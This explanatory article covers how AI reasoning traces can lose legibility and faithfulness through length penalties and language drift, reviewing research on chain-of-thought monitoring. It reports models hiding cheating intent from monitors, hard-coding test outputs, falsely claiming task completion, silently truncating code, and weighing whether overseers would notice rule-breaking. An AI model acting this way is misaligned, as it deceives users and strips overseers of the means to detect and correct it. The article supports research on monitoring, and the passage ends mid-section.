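# How AI reasoning traces become harder to read when no monitor penalises them

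## What a readable reasoning trace is and why models write one

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. That text is called its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Developers first encouraged models to write it because it improved their results on hard problems. People who read the trace can also sometimes see a model planning something it should not do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for two tricks that a frontier model used to pass tests without doing the work while OpenAI trained it on programming tasks. An automated monitor caught 60% of these cases when it was given only the model's actions, and 95% when it was also given the trace.

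The advantage lasts only as long as the trace is readable and contains what the reader is looking for. Nobody designed chains of thought to have either property. Today's traces mostly have both but could lose them, for reasons that depend on how the models work.

### Tokens, layers and rewards

A language model processes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that, in English, a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a typical layer first mixes information from earlier positions into each position's vector (called attention) and then transforms the result. After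 the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again. Each run is called a forward pass. A chain of thought is the text this loop produces before the answer begins.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human text. Later, outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final result without scoring the reasoning that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case of this second stage. DeepSeek-AI trained a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers and called the result R1-Zero. During training, the model produced 16 responses to each question. A simple rule scored each response on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning stood between the right markers, but not on the content of the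 reasoning.

The training procedure then compares each score with the rest of the group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a simple example that ignores the markers, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, which is how Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the scheme. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of correct responses, including those in the trace, more probable and the tokens of wrong responses less probable. It therefore constantly selects the trace's wording, but only for its contribution to the answer.

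During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer although no term in the reward favoured length. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI added further training stages for the released model, R1, partly to fix these problems.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

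The standard account of why traces are worth reading is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It combines a claim about architecture with one about training.

In a transformer, information passes from each layer to the next and from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Layer 41 can use what layer 40 computed at any earlier position, but layer 1 cannot. A chain of reasoning that stays inside the vectors can therefore only move up through the layers, and it ends at the top one. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token that the model has just written.

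Suppose a task takes 300 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model has 100 layers and uses one layer per step. The model cannot finish in its vectors alone, however many positions it has. It can finish if it uses the trace as working memory, writing down its intermediate result after step 100 and again after step 200, because each result then re-enters at the first layer as ordinary input.

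Doing more in parallel can get round this only to a limited extent. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) restates the argument in terms of circuit depth, which is the smallest number of successive elementary operations needed to compute something when any number of operations can run in parallel. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, including one kind of planning problem, have no shallow circuit. For such problems, running more operations in parallel can't replace taking more steps. The paper also calculates upper bounds on the number of successive operations that could fit between one readable token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Each operation is something like a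 single addition or multiplication, so these figures amount to far fewer reasoning steps.

The premise about architecture still seems to hold for most current models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this kind of depth mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This claim is fairly specific, but it is the company's account of its own product.

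The bottleneck forces a model to put information into the text, but the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code that a monitor couldn't understand. According to Korbak and colleagues, the natural-language prior works against this, because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as people do. Baker and colleagues explain how this tendency survives reinforcement learning. If a model writes that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, then skipping the tests becomes a more likely continuation than an honest fix. Sentences influence what follows through their ordinary meaning, so the useful sentences, which reinforcement learning rewards, are likely to be understandable too.

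When a task is difficult enough, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and humans can understand that chain of thought by default. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

The first half is more secure than the second. It is close to a theorem and will hold as long as the architecture does. The second is a tendency left over from pretraining, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it may weaken if developers scale up reasoning training a great deal. The depth measure of Sheffield and colleagues shows that the first half can hold even when the second fails. They count a written token as a readable bottleneck if its meaning originally came from pretraining, even where later reinforcement learning has made the trace illegible in practice, so a model could have an intact bottleneck by their standard and still write a trace that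 no one can follow.

Even where the property holds in full, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the trace for a hard task might contain the harmless part of the work while the model does the incriminating part within a forward pass.

### Having to think out loud, and tending to

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might think out loud. It has a necessity to do so when it cannot do the task without a written trace, and a propensity to do so when it could manage without one but writes one anyway. Similarly, a person usually needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, but may mutter while adding 7 and 5 even though they could do it silently.

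The distinction matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A readable trace with no sign of misbehaviour is decent evidence that none occurred if the misbehaviour would have required long written reasoning, but it proves little if the model merely tends to write such things down. Monitoring that relies on this tendency can still catch a good deal, but a change in the model's habits is enough to make it fail.

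Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports a suggestive result from a large set of tests built at OpenAI. In some of these tests, a model faces a task it cannot complete because tools or information are missing, and it misbehaves by claiming to have completed it. The model can tell that lie without working anything out, and in these tests they found misbehaviour that left no sign in the model's output. In the other tests of misconduct, the missed cases they investigated seemed to come from wrong labels rather than uninformative traces. We would expect this pattern if traces reveal misbehaviour largely because models need to write out their reasoning, but a handful of test environments cannot settle the question.

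It is an open question whether the worst harms require extended reasoning. Sabotage that takes planning and concealment probably does, but a model with standing authority over something important might cause such harm with one bad action.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers praise traces for three properties and do not always distinguish between them. Legibility is whether a reader can understand the words of the trace. Faithfulness is whether the trace describes what led the model to its answer. Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from what it is shown.

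Each can occur without the other two. The prompt for a multiple-choice chemistry question might mention that a professor favours C. If the model picks C because of that remark, a monitor has to judge from the trace whether the remark decided the answer.

Suppose the trace reads, "Heating drives off water, so the mass falls. Only C allows for that." The trace is legible, since any English speaker can follow it, but it gives a false account of where the answer came from. The model writes much the same thing when it does work the problem out, so the monitor can't tell from the trace whether it did so this time.

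Now suppose the trace reads "dren vo C, dren hask, fil C", where "dren" has come to stand for the professor's remark during training and "hask" for trusting it. The trace is faithful because it records exactly what drove the answer, but neither a human nor the monitor can decode it.

The last example is the trace "so so water the the so C C", which states nothing and which no one can follow. But suppose the model repeats words like this when it copies an answer and hardly ever otherwise. A monitor that has seen enough labelled examples can then use the repetition to predict the copying quite well, so the trace is monitorable even though it is neither legible nor faithful.

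The last case is far-fetched, but it fits the definition that Guan and colleagues use, which deliberately leaves out faithfulness. They also stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace. For example, a monitor that cannot read French cannot monitor a faithful trace written in French. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses this mathematically, with an upper bound on a monitor's error that is the sum of an information gap and an elicitation error. The information gap is large when the monitor cannot work out from the trace what the model will output. The elicitation error is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was. A stronger monitor reduces the elicitation error but cannot recover information that is missing from the trace, so pressures on the trace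 itself are hard to counter with better monitors.

There is some evidence that a real model's trace can influence its answer and still be hard to monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that examined computer code for security flaws. They removed a direction in its internal vectors that was associated with the written step "this code has a vulnerability". This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions, so the written step seems to have had some influence on the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, agreed exactly with human graders only 42% of the time, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The first result is just short of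 the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and grading technical arguments is harder than spotting an announced intention to cheat, so the study is better evidence that such traces can occur than that they are common.

In late 2025, ordinary reasoning traces were generally legible and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard benchmark questions that they had answered correctly. The traces were graded on legibility and on coverage, which is whether a trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Legibility averaged between 97% and almost 100%, and coverage between 95% and 99%. These figures describe favourable conditions, because they include only correct answers on tasks hard enough to require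 written reasoning. Newer models have also since replaced these five at the frontier.

### A score for monitorability

To compare monitorability across models one needs a number. Guan and colleagues use g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property, and the true negative rate is the share it passes among those that don't. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and passes 95 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags cases by flipping a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score random flagging can reach, whatever share of cases it flags. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

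F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and the true positive rate, is a more familiar choice but has two defects for this purpose. First, it ignores true negatives, so if 900 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags every run gets an F1 of 0.95. Second, it changes with the base rate. If 500 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, the monitor with a g-mean² of 0.76 makes 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, and its F1 is 0.86. If only 20 runs involve cheating, the same monitor makes 16 correct flags and 49 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.38, though its g-mean² is still 0.76. Models differ in how often they misbehave, and so does one model at different points in its training, so under F1 a model could look less monitorable simply because it misbehaves less often.

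The drawback of this stability is that g-mean² does not show that three flags in four are false in the second case, which an operator may care about. Guan and colleagues report anecdotally that false alarms have not been a big bottleneck in monitoring OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

Some of their tests need an adjusted version of the score. When experimenters add a hint to a prompt and ask whether it changed the answer, they can't label any single run with certainty, because the model might have picked the hinted option anyway. If the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets the maximum true positive score. When experimenters instead test whether a monitor can find a known solution method in the trace, they have no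 reliable negative examples, so they set the true negative rate at 1. Scores from different kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

### Pressures that need no monitor

The best-known way to ruin a trace is to train against a monitor. Baker and colleagues included a monitor in the reward, so that a model lost reward when its trace showed an intention to cheat. With a little of this training the model improved, but with more it learned to keep the intention out of the trace and went on cheating, which they call obfuscated reward hacking. The clear remedy is to leave the trace out of the reward and accept the resulting loss, which they call a monitorability tax. But a developer who does this could still end up with traces that are of no use to anyone. Training against a monitor selects against whatever the monitor looks for. Cheaper inference, longer training or a new architecture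 need not do so, but none of them requires the trace to stay readable. A trace that has decayed into shorthand at least looks damaged, while an obfuscated one looks clean, but a trace that has only become shorter can look clean too.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists two cases that lie in between. A trace can accidentally leak into the material a grader scores, and training on the final output can also change the trace because the same model writes both. In both cases, grading for appearances still affects the trace, but indirectly. The pressures that need no such grader differ in what they act on.

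Every token of reasoning takes time and money, so a developer can add a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer outputs, to shorten the reasoning. The model may then drop steps that a monitor needs.

The wording of a reasoning trace can change while its length stays the same. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not reward a model for using words in their usual sense, so its use of words may shift over a long training run, which is called semantic drift. The model still needs to write out intermediate steps, but it may lose the tendency it learned in pretraining to write them in ordinary language.

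In latent reasoning, a model carries out many steps in internal vectors that never become text, for instance by feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. A model with this loop can return information to its early layers without writing it out, which an ordinary transformer can't do, so the architectural half of Korbak and colleagues' argument no longer applies to it.

Even ordinary transformers can come to need a written trace for fewer tasks as models become able to do more within a forward pass. Monitoring the tasks that no longer require a trace then depends on the models' propensity to write out their reasoning anyway.

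Training data also affects how a model writes its traces. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs or internal states of another model or an earlier version of itself (the teacher). The student can pick up the teacher's way of writing, including garbled traces. Sheffield and colleagues also worry that a teacher that can reason at length in its vectors might pass on skills the student could not have acquired alone, such as hiding messages in an innocent-looking trace. They want companies to disclose when they use such teachers.

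## Penalties on the length and cost of reasoning

Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a small model distilled from R1 what 1 + 1 is. It took more than a page to answer, considering apples, fingers, binary numbers and set theory along the way. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not discourage this, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026).

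The extra tokens are expensive. Each one needs its own forward pass, so a long trace keeps the user waiting. In attention, each new token also draws on all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. The software also has to hold vectors for those earlier tokens in memory. A long trace leaves less room for the user's documents and tool results in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. Arora and Zanette warn that a company trying to match a competitor's offer could run a reasoning model at a loss.

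Asking a model to be brief does not always work. When Arora and Zanette told the same model to answer maths problems in fewer than 256 tokens, it used 3,435 on average, not much below the 3,815 it used with a limit of 4,096. Developers therefore build a preference for short reasoning into training.

The crudest length penalty cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, so a model that is still reasoning at that point never gets to answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, found that this works well if the rest of the training procedure is sound. Their models' outputs became over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods had reached. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalise extra tokens more on problems that the model usually solves and less on those it usually fails. This halved average token use without much loss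 of accuracy. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes many more variants, including one that rewards a model for hitting a length stated in the prompt.

### How a length penalty works

Arora and Zanette's version is simple, and later researchers have used it to study side effects. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns

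R = accuracy × (1 − α · sigmoid(z)), where z = (length − μ) / s

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean μ and standard deviation s are calculated from the lengths of the correct attempts at that problem, so z measures how long an attempt is compared with the correct ones. The sigmoid function maps z to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an attempt of average length. The developer sets α, between 0 and 1, to decide how much length matters. A correct answer always earns more than 1 − α and a wrong one earns nothing, so a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one.

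Suppose α is 0.4 and the model gives three correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation about 816, so z is −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The sigmoid turns these into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, and the rewards are about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69.

As in R1-Zero's training, the effect of each reward depends on how it compares with the others, here with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The difference determines how much more or less likely training makes an attempt's tokens. The table shows this difference for the three correct answers alone, and again when a fourth attempt is wrong.

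| Attempt | Reward | Push if all three attempts are correct | Push if a fourth attempt is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.91 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0 | – | −0.80 |

When every attempt at a problem is correct, training still discourages the longest one. When some attempts fail, the difference between right and wrong outweighs the length penalty, and training somewhat encourages even the longest correct answer. The penalty therefore discourages length most on problems the model finds easy. Arora and Zanette's results fit this. With α at 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems than after the same training without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on competition problems. They suggest another cause, that the lengths of correct attempts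 vary more, relative to their average, on easy problems. Either way, most of the cutting happens on problems where the model has the least need to reason in writing, and where a monitor depends on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down.

Accuracy fell only slightly. On a standard set of harder maths problems, setting α to 0.1 shortened responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. A revised version of the paper, which repeats the training runs, reports a 36% reduction in length and a 2.2% loss of accuracy.

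Small details of the procedure can make the pressure much stronger than the developer intended. One such detail is dividing by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek-AI does. If all three attempts in the example are correct, this makes α irrelevant. At α = 0.05 the rewards are 0.989, 0.975 and 0.961, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as at α = 0.4. When Arora and Zanette tried this, responses shortened so fast that accuracy fell sharply, and they left the division out.

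Length pressure can arise by accident. Arora and Zanette noticed that responses became shorter even with α at 0, when there was no length penalty. In the revised paper they trace this to their training software, which averaged the training signal over the tokens in each response. A token in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens was therefore reinforced three times as strongly as a token in an equally rewarded answer of 3,000. Responses on three maths benchmarks shortened by an average of 15% with this averaging and by less than 1% without it.

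Other designs penalise long correct answers less. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares the sigmoid reward with several alternatives on three small models, and describes a weighting that reinforces every correct response, whatever its length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence that training is more stable when the penalty applies only to correct answers, as it does in the formula above, though it calls the reason an open question.

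Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealised setting where the model can learn any behaviour and can reach a correct answer to every problem, the penalty does not reduce accuracy. The ideal model gives the shortest correct response to every prompt. This is efficient, but it makes monitoring harder because if a model can solve a problem within a forward pass, its shortest correct response contains no reasoning.

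### Leaving things out and using fewer words

A trace can get shorter because the model leaves out material the answer does not need or says the same thing in fewer words. "The mass falls when I heat it because the water evaporates, so the answer must be C" can become "water lost, mass down, C" without losing a step. A monitor can usually follow clipped phrasing like this until the abbreviations stop meaning anything to an outsider. The shorthand in the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to R1, shows that wording can move some way in this direction.

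Most of the shortening in Arora and Zanette's example seems to come from omission. After training with α at 0.4, the model answered the question about 1 + 1 in a trace of three sentences, which identified the two numbers, added them and stated the sum. The sentences are in ordinary English, but they no longer mention apples or set theory. The developers of another shortening method classified the steps in their model's maths traces and found a similar pattern, with a larger share of productive calculation and less filler, self-correction and exploration.

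Self-correction and exploration are also where a model might mention an option it shouldn't take. Suppose a model can pass a set of programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. In one attempt it writes, "The tests only use three inputs, so I'll return those values directly," and does so. In another it writes the same code without the remark. Both attempts pass, but the second earns a higher reward because it is shorter. The length penalty therefore favours the trace that hides the trick, even though the reward has no term for monitoring or for admitting the trick.

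However, a length penalty gives the model only a weak incentive to leave out the remark. If the remark takes 30 tokens, and the lengths of correct attempts vary as much as in the worked example, omitting it raises the reward by only about 0.004. Dropping 800 tokens of repeated checking raises it by about 0.1. A length penalty should therefore remove long digressions well before short admissions, unless the two tend to occur together. If the reward also depended on a monitor, the same remark could lose the model the whole reward.

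The effect of a length penalty also depends on whether the remark helps to bring about the cheating, as Baker and colleagues' account suggests it can. If the model would not hard-code the outputs without first writing that it will, it can't drop the remark and still cheat. If it would hard-code them anyway, the remark only adds to the length being penalised. Length penalties are therefore more likely to remove disclosures that depend on propensity than those that depend on necessity.

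Emmons and colleagues' two grades partly separate terseness from omission, since terse wording should lower legibility and missing steps should lower coverage. They published their grading prompt so that developers could track the effects of design decisions, and an obvious use would be to grade a model before and after it trains under a length penalty. But a trace can have full coverage and still leave out the real reason for the answer, such as a professor's remark. Finding that kind of omission requires knowing what influenced the model and checking whether the trace mentions it.

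### Conflicting results on faithfulness

During a two-week research sprint in early 2026, two researchers tried to determine how a length penalty affects the faithfulness of a model's reasoning. They found that faithfulness rose under the penalty, although by their account Arora and Zanette had tested their own models and found that it fell.

They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 maths problems with the sigmoid reward. They also examined the versions of the distilled R1 model that Arora and Zanette had trained. They tested each model on 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace disclosed the reason. Models whose maths traces had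 shortened more in training disclosed the hint more often, and the relationship was nearly linear.

Most of the disagreement comes from what counts as disclosure. Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The later researchers asked a language model to judge whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. A trace that reads "the professor thinks it's C, but I should work this out for myself" counts as disclosure under the first test but not the second. The second test is better at detecting faithfulness, because the model switched to C after it saw the hint, yet the trace presents the answer as independent of the hint.

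The pair checked this explanation by going back to the mention-based count on Arora and Zanette's models. They reproduced the original figures, within the margin of error, for all but one model. Under the stricter definition, the same models' faithfulness rose with the penalty for every type of hint.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose that, out of 100 answers that follow the hint, 20 have traces containing an admission that the hint decided the answer, 50 have traces that mention the hint but contain a claim that it was set aside, and 30 have traces that never mention it. After training with a penalty, the numbers might be 30, 25 and 45. Mentions have fallen from 70 to 55, while admissions have risen from 20 to 30. This is a mixed result for a monitor, because there are more honest traces and fewer misleading ones, but also more that omit the hint, and even a misleading mention can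 alert a careful reader to it.

This arithmetic assumes that both counts come from the same traces, which is uncertain because the position of the hint also changes the results. Disclosure rates varied considerably with whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to match the earlier figures. For their main experiments they put it in the middle, where it caused the most switching. Disclosure rates therefore depend partly on the prompt and are comparable only when the hint is in the same place.

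### Why might shorter traces disclose more?

One explanation is that training only changed how often the model wrote traces of each length. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that faithful traces tended to be shorter than unfaithful ones on this kind of test, perhaps because building a false justification takes more words than saying that one is trusting the professor. If the penalty made the model write its naturally short traces more often, disclosure would rise without any other change in its behaviour.

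The two researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B. They measured how often the original model disclosed the hint at each trace length, then calculated how often it would have done so overall if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the penalised model's. For the model with the strongest penalty, the change in trace length left about 59% of the rise in faithfulness unexplained. Among traces of similar length, the penalised models still disclosed the hint more often.

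The researchers did not find out why disclosure rose. The maths problems contained no hints, so training could not have rewarded disclosure directly. They looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponded to faithfulness, but found no reliable one. They also used the word "wait" as a sign that the model was reconsidering, and counted how often it appeared. Reconsidering became rarer over the training run, but among traces of similar length, disclosure was more common in those with more reconsidering. The decline in reconsidering therefore does not explain the rise in disclosure.

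In a second test, the researchers asked each model, after it had answered, whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked in both positive and negative forms to cancel out any tendency to say yes. The penalised model admitted the influence more often when its trace had mentioned the hint. It also did so when the researchers showed it the original model's trace instead of its own. Part of the change thus seems to be that the penalised model more readily attributes an answer to a hint, whichever model wrote the reasoning. That may be useful to an overseer, but it is not the same as a trace reporting its own causes more accurately.

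### Shortcuts that the trace does not mention

The same models also took more shortcuts, only some of which were visible in the reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. With 100 attempts per model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. A monitor could have spotted the shortcut, since the trace showed the model working by paragraph. Telling the model to go step by step made it check word by word again.

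The result was more worrying on a programming test in which the model had to take one function out of a larger block of code, make it stand alone, and return the complete revised program. The most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the rest, but on two of the tasks it often stopped just before the place where the old function had been, omitting everything after that point. A language model that read the traces could not detect the omission, because they contained nothing about leaving code out.

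The model only had to copy the code that it left out. When the researchers reordered the program so that a later part needed a real change, performance recovered completely. They regard this as a mild form of laziness that doesn't affect the substance of the task, which seems fair, though the user had asked for the whole program and would have received a broken one. The penalty counted the tokens of both the answer and the trace, so training encouraged the model to shorten both. A developer could avoid that by penalising only the trace, but this would increase the relative pressure on the part that a monitor reads.

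Here the omission was easy to find in the output. The trace would have mattered more if the consequences had been harder to see, for example if the model had skipped a security check but reported it as done. The experiment shows that after this kind of training, a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Because the original model rarely took this shortcut, the experiment does not show that the penalty made the model less likely to mention shortcuts it would have taken anyway.

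All of these models are small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones can do more without writing anything down. The researchers also could not compress Qwen3-4B's output below about 15% of its original length without damaging its abilities. Within that range, faithfulness rose steadily as the output got shorter, but it cannot keep rising indefinitely, because an empty trace discloses nothing. In every version of Qwen3-4B, disclosure was most common in traces of roughly the same intermediate length and less common in shorter ones, so a stronger penalty might push the model past the peak. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, since a model that trusts a professor has no particular reason to hide it and may behave differently from one that is sabotaging a task.

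### Longer traces are easier to monitor

OpenAI's tests of larger models seem at first to show the opposite. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they think. Guan and colleagues ran several models at different settings and found that g-mean² generally rose with the length of the trace. Monitors did poorly when they had only short traces or actions to read, and the researchers doubt that anyone could rely on such monitors to catch dangerous behaviour unless monitoring improves greatly. Monitorability was much better at medium and high effort.

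The experiment does not test whether a length penalty makes models harder to monitor. Turning down the effort setting gives the same model less time to think without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A length penalty changes the weights over thousands of attempts, favouring whatever kind of short trace still leads to the right answer. A model trained this way may therefore leave out different things from one that is only given less time. It might learn to put the important points first, or to omit points that nobody checks.

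On the tests that needed no tools, o3-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, had a better combination of short traces and high monitorability than its successors o3 and o4-mini. Something about how a model writes, besides length, must therefore also affect what a monitor can learn from its trace.

These results conflict less with the hint experiments than they appear to, because the tasks differed. The hint experiments measured how often a trace states that a hint influenced the answer to a multiple-choice question, which takes one sentence. Guan and colleagues averaged over many kinds of task, including sabotage of a code repository and maths problems where the monitor has to identify which theorem the model used. For the maths problems, a longer trace has room for more of the steps that the monitor needs. A penalty could therefore improve disclosure of simple influences while making complicated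 work harder to follow, although nobody has shown both effects in the same model.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, lists limits on reasoning length first among several ways in which reinforcement learning could harm monitorability. When the company followed two of its frontier models through training, the average monitorability score did not fall materially. But on some tasks that a model could manage with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint, the traces became shorter during training and monitorability dropped. This comes closer to showing the effect of a penalty than the comparison of effort settings does, because the weights changed. However, it compares earlier and later stages of one run, and isolating the effect would require two runs that differ only in whether the reward includes a length penalty.

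If a short trace omits something, the overseer may still be able to ask the model about it. Guan and colleagues put follow-up questions to models that had already answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially at low effort. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the second trace contained much of the useful information. OpenAI notes that an operator can ask these questions afterwards and generate the extra tokens only for cases that deserve a closer look. That would preserve most of the savings from short reasoning, but the operator must already have a reason to be suspicious. When the original trace looks clean, as it did in the programming test, the operator needs a reason from outside the trace.

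## How wording changes over long reinforcement learning

A trace can become harder to read without getting shorter. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) quotes a trace that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, produced before it had any safety training. The model had been told not to use code for intermediate calculations and was considering whether anyone would notice if it did. It wrote that "using code to compute is parted of conversation" and that the overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess what these phrases mean, but they are not standard English, and nobody had trained the model to write that way.

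### How a strange word can spread

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores each response as a whole. When 4 of 16 responses are correct, the procedure that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero gives every word in the correct responses the same positive weight in training, about +1.73. This includes the step that solved the problem, a stray "hmm" and a word in the wrong language.

Some wording spreads because it helps the model reach the right answer. If a clipped phrase or an unusual use of a word does this more often than normal wording, it appears in more of the correct responses, and training makes it more common. Guan and colleagues point out that human language could be more compressed, so a model might settle on something more efficient, particularly if its reasoning has to fit into a limited space.

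Other wording spreads because it appears alongside useful reasoning. Suppose a model happens to write "illusions" just before it double-checks a result. Double-checking leads to more correct answers, so training reinforces the whole sequence, including the useless word. A length penalty would discourage the word only slightly, because it adds just one token.

Chance can also spread a word that has no connection with success. The pushes in a group add up to zero (4 × 1.73 equals 12 × 0.58, apart from rounding), so on average training doesn't change such a word's probability. In any one group, though, the word may appear mostly in correct responses or mostly in wrong ones, which changes its probability a little. These small changes accumulate. Someone who takes 10,000 steps, each randomly to the left or right, typically ends up about 100 steps from the start. Guan and colleagues list this kind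 of noise among the reasons a model's language could slowly drift.

Older training methods discouraged such changes. As Korbak and colleagues note, nearly all of the training signal used to come from text that people had written or judged, whereas a program that checks the answer to a sum does not assess the prose. A developer can still limit drift by penalising the model when its token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. *DeepSeek-R1* describes such a penalty in R1-Zero's training, but with a weight of only 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow drift but did not hold R1-Zero to its original way of writing.

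How the odd wording arose matters for monitoring. A monitor that cannot decode a strange word misses part of the reasoning if the word contributes to it, but can skip the word if it is filler. Researchers disagree about which case is more common, and about whether wording drifts by default.

### Earlier studies and a proof

Researchers saw this kind of drift before reasoning models existed. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained simple agents together from scratch, rewarding them only for reaching their goals, and the agents developed a language-like code out of abstract symbols. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) started with models that already knew some language and had them play games in which one describes an object and another has to pick it out. The meanings of words shifted during training. The games allowed this because two players who both use "cat" to mean dogs win as often as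 two who use it to mean cats.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) discussed how a model rewarded by a sentiment classifier can learn to repeat the same token. This case differs from the others because the classifier scored the text itself, so the repetition earned the reward directly. Outcome-based training does not score the reasoning trace.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, review this history and try to prove when drift is possible. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of outcome-based training in which a program can check the answer. They define the drift of a model as

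drift = average over prompts x of KL( human(· | x) ‖ model(· | x) )

Here "human" is the probability distribution over combinations of trace and answer that a person would write, and "model" is the same distribution for the model. KL divergence measures how poorly the model distribution predicts samples from the human one. It is zero when the two match and grows very large if the model almost never writes things that people do write.

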